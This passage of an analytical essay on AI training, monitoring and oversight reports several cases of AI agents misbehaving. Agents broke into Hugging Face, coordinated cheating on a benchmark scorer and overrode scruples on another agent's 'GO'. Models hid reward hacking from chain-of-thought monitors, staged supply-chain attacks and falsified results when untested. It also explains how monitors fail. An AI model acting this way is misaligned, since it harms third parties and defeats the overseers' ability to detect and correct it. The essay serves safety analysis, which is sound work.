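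The last row of the table is the most discouraging for the population-wide strategy. A developer may know that a dangerous failure exists and have trained against it, but still be unable to tell whether the training helped. With 3 million sessions before the training and 3 million after it, the expected counts would be 3 and 1.5, and chance often produces differences that large.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. Suppose one in a million sessions fails, and 1 percent of sessions produce 90 percent of the failures. The failure rate in those sessions is then 90 in a million, so about 33,000 samples from them would give a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Extrapolating from the riskiest queries, as Jones and colleagues do, also reduces the number of samples needed. However, oversampling requires some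 idea of which conversations are risky, and it would teach the developer almost nothing about the 10 percent of failures that occur elsewhere.

Larger samples also can't reveal a failure that depends on something missing from the old conversations. If a new model has a tool that its predecessor lacked, users' past messages won't include the requests that lead the model to misuse it. OpenAI therefore treats simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing. Even with both methods available, Anthropic says it is still hard to reliably find a model's most concerning behaviors before release.

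### Whether OpenAI patched the known failures

Astra improved most on tests that resemble problems OpenAI already knew about. In two tests that drew on the Hugging Face incident, attacks on the honeypot and obedience to the message board both fell from more than half of runs to none. Failures fell by about half to two thirds on the workplace tasks and in the coding simulation, which cover a wider range of situations. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, as saying that the drops to nearly zero did not encourage him. They suggested to him "whack-a-mole," in which a developer fixes particular behaviors but not the drives behind them.

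The improvement was uneven. In the coding simulation, the odds of a serious flag roughly halved. If training had halved the odds of misbehavior everywhere, Sol's rate of 55.4 percent on the honeypot would have fallen to about 38 percent.

Patching isn't the only possible explanation for uneven improvement, because a model that had learned to respect boundaries might also improve most where the boundary is clear. Breaking into the system that runs a test is plainly wrong, but it takes judgment to decide whether a request to investigate a bug includes permission to read a secret key. OpenAI says that misaligned behavior in coding generally comes from being eager to finish and interpreting the user's instructions too permissively.

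Monitor errors could also make the improvement in the coding simulation look smaller than it was. If 15 of the serious flags for each model were false alarms, real cases would have fallen from 58 to 19, or by 67 percent.

On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI clarified how its tests related to Astra's training. It built the tests involving blocked commands and warnings after training finished, so Astra could not have practiced on them. It developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident, but says it did not create any honeypot training exercises to target that test or reproduce the incident.

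This rules out the crudest form of patching, training a model on the test itself, but OpenAI could still have trained Astra on many situations of the same general type. In an account published before the release, OpenAI said it had focused especially on respect for security and safety restrictions and on staying within the authorized scope. The training evidently carried over to new situations, though unevenly. In the two tests OpenAI built after training, Astra never tried to evade a blocked command, but it looked for a way around a warning or an access error in 19 percent of runs.

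How much patching can achieve depends partly on what causes the misbehavior. The Redwood Research post on misaligned AIs speculates that current models have a fairly general tendency to try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. It attributes much of this behavior to a jumble of motives that worked well in training rather than to one coherent aim. If so, training can remove many of these motives one at a time. Those that remain will tend to be the ones that training rarely brings out, which may also be the hardest to find in tests.

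Some OpenAI research also suggests that broad lessons can fail to carry over. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AI behavior, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The effects did not extend to a separate, more realistic set of chat and agent tests. Li and colleagues had more success with documents that explained a model's values, so the method may work only with some models or some kinds of document.

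### What happened when the rules were clearer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra a test that OpenAI had not designed. Models had recently carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The institute placed Astra in very difficult simulated hacking exercises, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach a real system.

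When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source code and invented identities to deceive the developers. In some runs, it first made legitimate contributions to win their trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number of runs with attacks fell to 2 of 500.

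One clarification therefore reduced the attacks about thirtyfold, as much as the 2025 training had reduced covert actions. Adding it takes almost no effort and doesn't change the weights. But it works only where someone has thought to include it, and two attacks in 500 runs is still far more than one in a million. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of scope, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and often went beyond it anyway, so it wasn't simply overlooking the limits. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

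UK AISI has had a similar problem in its own work. OpenAI describes 19 events in one of the institute's hacking evaluations, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The institute had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It had told them which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but it intended to authorize attacks only inside the simulated networks. The institute called the resulting behavior "possible, sustained, and new."

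In a post on September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is stronger evidence for Greenblatt's view than the unevenness of OpenAI's results, because the test came from outside OpenAI and closely resembled known incidents. But Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behavior.

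### Models that recognize tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it behaves better as a result, a low failure rate in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Developers of ordinary software rarely have this problem, because programs don't usually check whether they are being tested.

Models can easily recognize conventional tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether sessions came from tests or real use. It classified almost all sessions from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. In a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment data when asked.

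Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. In the 2025 work, OpenAI and Apollo edited the models' chains of thought and found that covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and rarer when they added it. Awareness of being tested had also increased after the training against covert actions, so it could explain part of the thirtyfold improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased it too, so the problem is likely to grow even if developers never train against scheming. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

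Apollo found that, at a high setting for reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo couldn't read Sol's chain of thought, so it had no figure for Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

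Apollo was so cautious because its data fit both a very low and a high rate of falsification when Astra doesn't suspect a test. Suppose Astra always behaved well in the runs where it recognized the data-labeling test. If it recognized the test in 41 percent of the 10,000 runs, the 17 falsifications came from the other 5,900, a rate of 0.29 percent. But if it recognized the test in 99 percent of runs and usually didn't write this down, the falsifications came from only 100 runs, and the rate could be 17 percent.

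Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. A model that believes nothing is real may be careless, so UK AISI's test could exaggerate what Astra would do to a real project. But the institute notes that models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of scope, so the same carelessness could occur outside a test. Sol sometimes reasoned about how OpenAI had set up the honeypot, and it still attacked the planted servers in more than half of runs.

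Simulated deployment makes models less likely to recognize a test, but may not solve the problem for newer models. In the coding simulation, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks and Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism score of 42.6 percent, because the original sessions came from several models. But Sol was the judge in that comparison, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. Excluding tasks where a model mentions being tested also doesn't remove those where it recognizes the test without saying so, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

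## Whether training and monitoring weaken or strengthen each other

The earlier estimate that a training fix and a monitor could together avert 62 percent of the harm assumed the two work independently. In practice, developers use what monitors find to decide how to train the next model, and training changes the behavior and written reasoning that monitors check.

### From incidents to tests

Monitoring helps training most when it finds a failure nobody had thought of. During limited internal use, OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI built new adversarial tests from these failures and worked on the model until it did better on those tests. The model also behaved more safely in deployment.

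OpenAI published no figures for this effect, but it is plausible, because a test built from an incident starts from a situation that came up in practice. A developer who also trains on the incident has to keep some versions of it out of training for use as tests, because the model may learn the particular case without the general lesson. For example, engineers who wrote 20 variations on the disguised authentication token could train on ten and test on the other ten.

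Training can also help monitoring by reducing minor misbehavior, which leaves reviewers more time for serious cases. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received about 3,200 fewer low-severity flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training a model against the failures a monitor finds lowers the monitor's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, even if the model never learns to hide anything. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times and the monitor catches 800 of the failures. Training removes 90 percent of those 800 but has no effect on the 200 that the monitor missed. That leaves 280 failures, of which the monitor catches 80, so its sensitivity has dropped from 80 to 29 percent. Flags have fallen by 90 percent but failures by only 72 percent, so a developer who judges the training by the number of flags will overestimate its effect.

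### Penalties that teach concealment

The danger is greater if the developer penalizes the model during training whenever the monitor flags it. The model can then earn a higher reward either by not misbehaving or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't recognize.

Suppose a model can solve 30 percent of its training tasks honestly but can pass all of them by cheating. A pass earns one point and a flag costs two. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought. It flags 90 percent of the cheating that the model discusses there, 20 percent of the cheating it doesn't mention, and no honest work. These are the average rewards:

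- Honest work earns 0.3.
- Cheating openly earns 1 − 0.9 × 2, or −0.8.
- Cheating silently earns 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.6.

Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1 point. The penalty makes open cheating the worst choice, but silent cheating still earns twice as much as honest work. A penalty above 3.5 points would make silent cheating earn less than honest work, but no penalty would be large enough if the monitor never caught silent cheating. With a real monitor, a larger penalty would also do more damage when the monitor mistook honest work for cheating.

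This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so if some of the cheating happens to be silent at the start, training will strengthen the silent cheating.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger reasoning model's chain of thought and catch it cheating on programming tasks. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the model's reward. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but too much taught it to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought while still cheating at a significant rate. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax," giving up the early gains from such training so that the chain of thought stays informative.

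Google later produced a similar result by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

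If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every openly discussed hack and no silent ones would have recorded a 10 percent drop in hacking when it had actually risen 26 percent. Counting only suspicious words would have been even more misleading.

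In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The evidence that the penalty caused the additional hacking is weaker, because models often learn to exploit flawed graders during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

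### Keeping monitor results out of the grading

OpenAI has a rule against using monitor results to grade individual training runs. Its staff can still study the results, write new tests and change the training in response.

Training a model against a monitor can reveal far more about the monitor than using it to choose between trained versions. If the monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of a million training attempts, the training process can receive up to a million bits about what the monitor flags. If people train ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags, their choice conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Choosing between versions still favors a model that happens to evade the monitor, but much more weakly.

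Such a rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had been able to read chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and argued that the effect was small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* summarizes OpenAI's two arguments, that access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the rewards these graders gave, and that OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

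Redwood Research did not think the accident made much difference to the direct danger from the model. It was concerned that the model might have learned to leave worrying thoughts, such as a desire for power, out of its reasoning, causing OpenAI to miss evidence of misalignment. The problem could also spread to later models trained partly on its outputs. A steady average score offers only limited reassurance, because a thought that appears once in 100,000 sessions could disappear without changing the average.

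The rule also can't fully remove the incentive to conceal. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions throughout Astra's training, and any such penalty depends on detecting the behavior, which a model can also learn to evade. The rule protects a second source of evidence that the developer can use to check whether the penalties worked.

### Astra behaves better and reveals less

Astra misbehaved less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI measured this by having one model perform a task and another answer a question about what it had done. In some tests, for instance, the researchers added a hint to the task, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. They compared three monitors, which differed in what they could read:

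| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, but it remained in two of the tests. The better result for actions was partly real, since Astra's final answers mentioned the influence of hints more often, but the monitor's mistakes about Sol also contributed.

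Astra also depends less on written reasoning. UK AISI estimated how long people take to solve the math problems that each model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra has more control than Sol or GPT-5.5 over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI told the models how to write their chains of thought, for example using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. But monitors that could read everything usually did much better than those limited to the chain of thought, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking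 text.

Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Direct penalties probably don't explain the change, since OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant pressure on the chain of thought. The increase coincided with Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning. If that ability is the cause, making a model more capable can weaken monitoring even when the developer avoids putting grading pressure on the chain of thought.

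Other developers may have had the same problem without noticing. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

The decline also makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. In the coding simulation, OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 60 percent of Astra's, the real reduction would be about 38 percent instead of 53. The monitor's sensitivity would have had to fall from 80 to about 37 percent for there to be no improvement. That would be a very large drop, so some of the improvement is probably real. This objection applies less to the honeypot result, which depends on whether Astra attacked the planted servers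 and not on what it wrote about them.

OpenAI warns that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehavior. The system card gives no figure for the company's limit on further decline, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

Asking Astra to be more open may not help much. In one coding test, OpenAI prompted the model to make its reasoning easier to monitor, and it seemed unable to do so. The company is looking at training methods that would encourage openness without rewarding concealment. It is also looking at evidence other than the chain of thought, such as activation monitoring and "confessions," in which a model reports its own misbehavior.

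### Why successful training makes each find more expensive

Training can make monitoring less efficient even if the monitor stays just as accurate. In the worked example of 10 million sessions, the monitor flagged eight of the ten dangerous sessions and 10,000 harmless ones. If training removes nine of the ten dangerous sessions, the monitor will flag 0.8 dangerous sessions on average, but still about 10,000 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value falls from 0.08 to 0.008 percent. At ten minutes per flag, finding one dangerous session takes about 2,080 hours of review instead of 210.

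The effect depends on how common the behavior was to begin with. With the same sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 99.9 percent, a tenfold cut in the base rate has these results:

| Base rate before training | Base rate after training | Predictive value before | Predictive value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.08% | 0.008% |

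Training that reduces a common misbehavior also removes many of the flags, because most of them were correct before training. If the misbehavior is rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, which training doesn't reduce, so reviewers do about the same amount of work after training and find a tenth as many cases.

OpenAI's coding simulation falls nearer the top of the table. If each model had 15 false alarms, as assumed earlier, 79 percent of Sol's serious flags would have been correct, compared with 56 percent of Astra's. Reviewers would have had fewer than half as many flags to read for Astra, but they would have spent a larger share of their time on harmless sessions.

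Monitoring reduces the benefit of training in the same way. Without monitoring, the training in the worked example prevents nine of the ten failures. If monitoring is in place and every correct flag leads to an intervention in time, only two failures remain, and the training prevents 1.8 of them. Each strategy prevents less harm once the other is working well, so the two compete for money here, although Rose thought they seldom competed.

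A developer could reasonably respond by reviewing fewer flags for failures that do little damage, but this would be riskier for a failure that could kill people. The next model may also fail more often, and monitoring is one of the few ways to find out.

When failures are rarer, a developer also takes longer to collect real incidents to turn into tests. Before the training, at eight correct flags per 10 million sessions, collecting 20 real cases would take about 25 million sessions. After the training, it would take about 250 million. The developer will therefore have to rely more on simulated attacks to train the model and to check that the monitor still works.

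### Monitors that training never touches

A developer can test whether training has improved a model or taught it to hide its failures by using one monitor to guide training and keeping a second in reserve. Suppose each monitor catches 80 of 100 failures before training, and the training monitor catches only eight afterward. If the reserve monitor also catches about eight, the model probably improved. If it still catches 60, the model has mostly learned to avoid the training monitor, or training fixed only the kinds of failure that monitor detects.

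OpenAI already uses a similar method for jailbreaks. Automated attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Astra resisted most of that attacker's prompts too, which is better evidence of general resistance than success against familiar attackers would be.

A reserve monitor is a weak check if it uses the same evidence as the training monitor. A model that learns to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought will get past every monitor that reads only the chain of thought, including those not used in training. The reserve monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as the model's activations or the files and servers it changed. Goodfire's probes could work as long as nobody used them to penalize the model during training.

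A reserve monitor may have the same blind spots as the model it watches if the two share much of their training. This is a risk because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. They propose placing independent evaluators inside the company to test specific claims about its monitoring, including that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect an AI system running without authorization, and that they are trustworthy. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this kind of evaluation with OpenAI.

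Keeping a reserve monitor independent gets harder when it finds something serious, because the developer will want to fix the problem. The developer can stop the session or repair a faulty training task that rewarded the behavior without compromising the monitor's independence. But if the developer repeatedly trains the model until the reserve monitor stops flagging it, that monitor becomes another training monitor, and the developer needs a new one to find out whether the fix worked.

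## Failures that many instances share, and harms that one failure can cause

Rose's arithmetic adds up separate cases of illness. Five heart attacks are five times as bad as one, and one man's heart attack doesn't cause his neighbor to have one. Most of the comparisons of training and monitoring so far also rely on the assumptions that harms add up and that cases are independent, but both can be wrong for AI.

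### When one failure is enough

Some failures would be so bad that a second one would hardly matter, such as helping someone start a deadly pandemic. What matters then is the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. If each of *N* sessions independently has the same chance *p* of failing, it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The table applies this to 10 million sessions. The training fix halves the risk in every session. The monitor catches four in five dangerous sessions, and the response always comes in time, so a fifth of the risk remains.

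| Risk per session | Neither | Training fix | Monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.995% | 99.3% | 86.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 63.2% | 39.3% | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

At a risk of one in a million, the training fix prevents five of the ten expected failures, but at least one is still almost certain. At one in a billion, it cuts the chance of any failure nearly in half. The monitor does better in every row only because it removes 80 percent of the risk instead of 50, and a training fix that removed 80 percent would do just as well.

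When harms add up, each strategy prevents less once the other is working. In the top row, the training fix prevents more once the monitor is working. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe by less than one percentage point on its own, but by 23 points if the monitor is already in place. A developer who expects ten failures would have to cut that number about a thousandfold to bring the chance of any failure down to 1 percent. Even if training achieved a thirtyfold reduction, as OpenAI and Apollo measured for covert actions, a monitor would still have to stop 97 percent of the remaining failures.

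The right row also depends on the period. With 10 million sessions a day, a failure that happens once in a billion sessions has a 1 percent chance of occurring on any given day but a 97 percent chance of occurring within a year. Halving the risk per session lowers the yearly chance only to 84 percent. It also doubles the average wait for the first failure, from 100 days to 200, which helps if the developer uses the time to find a better fix.

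### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. OpenAI was running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

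Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI could in principle have treated unsolved tasks as a risk factor, since its test results showed which ones they were.

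METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that the agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and replied, and the service became a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

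The agents were trying to pass tasks they couldn't solve. They quickly worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

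The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

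If OpenAI was running at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 percent of them joined the attack. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. The agents that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat, so the board doesn't explain all of this difference. But the agents clearly influenced each other. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

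OpenAI had used its chain-of-thought monitors mainly for internal coding and did not run them on these evaluations. It had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. OpenAI got a security alert about its agents on July 19 and linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face the next day, nine days after it began.

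OpenAI found that its newer monitoring system would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of these behaviors, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of failure.

An alert also has to lead to action. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, heavy use by the agents took the software service offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board. It resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day.

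OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Responders now have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

Many of the agents in the July attack ran on the same weights, which came from training that had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorized communication. In Rose's terms, that training was a cause of incidence. The agents also shared a software service and a set of impossible tasks, and they read each other's messages.

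Suppose a model runs 10 million sessions a month. In any month, there is a 1 percent chance that something makes every session more dangerous, for example a faulty tool that all the instances use. The risk per session is one in 100,000 in a bad month and one in a billion in a normal one. If *q* is the chance of a bad month, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the risks per session in bad and normal months, the chance of at least one failure in a month is:

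*q*[1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ] + (1 − *q*)[1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᴺ]

This comes to about 2 percent. The average risk per session is about one in 10 million, and independent sessions with that risk would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one failure. The shared cause therefore makes months with failures much rarer, but a bad month has about 100 failures, whereas independent sessions would almost never produce more than five.

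This clustering helps if a single failure is catastrophic, because the same number of failures falls in fewer months, but it hurts if the worst harm requires many instances to fail together. METR thought the agents on the message board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Clustering also makes a clean record less reassuring. In this example, the developer has a 79 percent chance of seeing no failures for a year. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below one in 40 million, when the true average is four times that. Using the rule means treating the 120 million sessions as separate pieces of evidence, but here they are closer to 12 pieces, one for each month.

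### Why one case can warn about every copy

Shared causes also make a single confirmed failure very informative. Suppose the developer finds one in the first 100,000 sessions of a month. The chance of at least one failure that early is 63 percent in a bad month but only 0.01 percent in a normal one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this is a bad month rises from 1 percent to 98 percent. In a bad month, about 99 more failures would be expected if nobody intervened.

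The developer can therefore prevent many more failures by suspending every instance than by stopping only the flagged ones. Catching a failure in a few dangerous sessions then leads to a response that protects the whole population. If the developer stops only flagged instances, a monitor that catches four failures in five would miss about 20 of the 100 failures in a bad month. If the developer suspends the model at the first confirmed catch, an average of only 0.25 failures will have slipped past the monitor. Even with a monitor that catches just one failure in 20, suspending the model would let about 19 failures through instead of 95.

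By July 25, OpenAI had responded to the July attack by stopping all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, including copies that had never had contact with the message board.

Suspending everything for every flag would be too disruptive. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, the monitor raised about 10,000 false alarms, so the developer would need to confirm a failure first. Confirmation takes time, and some shared causes may leave no time for it. If a faulty update to a tool makes thousands of instances delete files in the same minute, all the damage will be done by the time the developer can respond to the first alert.

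The monitor may also miss many failures for the same reason. If it has an independent one-in-five chance of missing each failure, its chance of missing ten in a row is about one in 10 million. But if all the instances hide their behavior in the same way, the monitor may miss every one of them. The July agents used the board to share their tools for altering transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. A future group of agents might try to fool people and disguise its reasoning. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

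Suspending one model may not be enough, because others can share the cause. Sol and the research model both took part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left behind. It used the material to create a new administrator credential. The earlier agents' misbehavior had made the shared systems more dangerous, whichever model used them later.

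### A bad update reaches everyone

A broad training fix changes every instance of a model, so a mistake in it can affect every user at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it could also encourage their anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, and restoring the previous version took about a day.

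In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before release, some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its other results looked good. Rose's rule that people who add something new should have to show it is safe would have applied here, although it's hard to test for a side effect that nobody has thought to measure.

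The usual protection against this is a staged release, where the developer first gives an update to a small share of users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update spoils one session in 100, and the product runs 10 million sessions a day. If everyone gets the update and the developer withdraws it after three days, it will have spoiled 300,000 sessions, compared with 3,000 if only 1 percent of sessions had used it.

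A small first stage can quickly reveal common problems but not rare ones. With 100,000 sessions a day, the developer needs less than an hour for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions. A failure that happens once in a million sessions takes 30 days, and one that happens once in a billion takes about 82 years. The small stage still limits the danger from failures too rare to show up. If a failure happens once in a million sessions, the chance that it occurs at least once on the first day is 9.5 percent in the small stage, compared with almost 100 percent if everyone has the update.

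The developer also has to measure the right thing. Before fully releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor test for flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered. A longer trial that measured only approval might have made OpenAI even more confident in the update.

Staging also delays good fixes. Suppose the old model fails dangerously ten times a day, and an update would prevent all ten failures. Keeping the update at 1 percent of sessions for a week would allow about 69 failures that a full release would have prevented. When the existing failure is severe, the developer may have to expand the release faster, or add temporary monitoring for users still waiting for the update.

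Staged deployment worked for OpenAI's long-running model, since limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI for withdrawing access but shares Greenblatt's concern about fixing failures one at a time as they appear. He warns that a developer who keeps patching "the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb.

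OpenAI planned to release Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in stages, first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. A limited first stage reduces misuse as well as accidents, because the company can choose who takes part.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for three stages: research in sandboxes, internal use, and release to customers. The Hugging Face attack began in the first stage, with agents that were monitored less than OpenAI's customers would have been. A model can do serious damage before anyone outside the company can use it, so a staged release protects the public only if the early stages are well contained. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol.

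Developers could also run sessions on more than one set of weights. Suppose each of two model versions independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If half of the sessions use each version, the chance that every session has such a flaw falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least some do rises to about 2 percent. Using two versions lowers the risk of a disaster that requires most instances to fail, but raises the risk of one that a single failure can cause. Flaws in two versions from one company are unlikely to be independent, because the versions usually share much of their training data and many of their graders.
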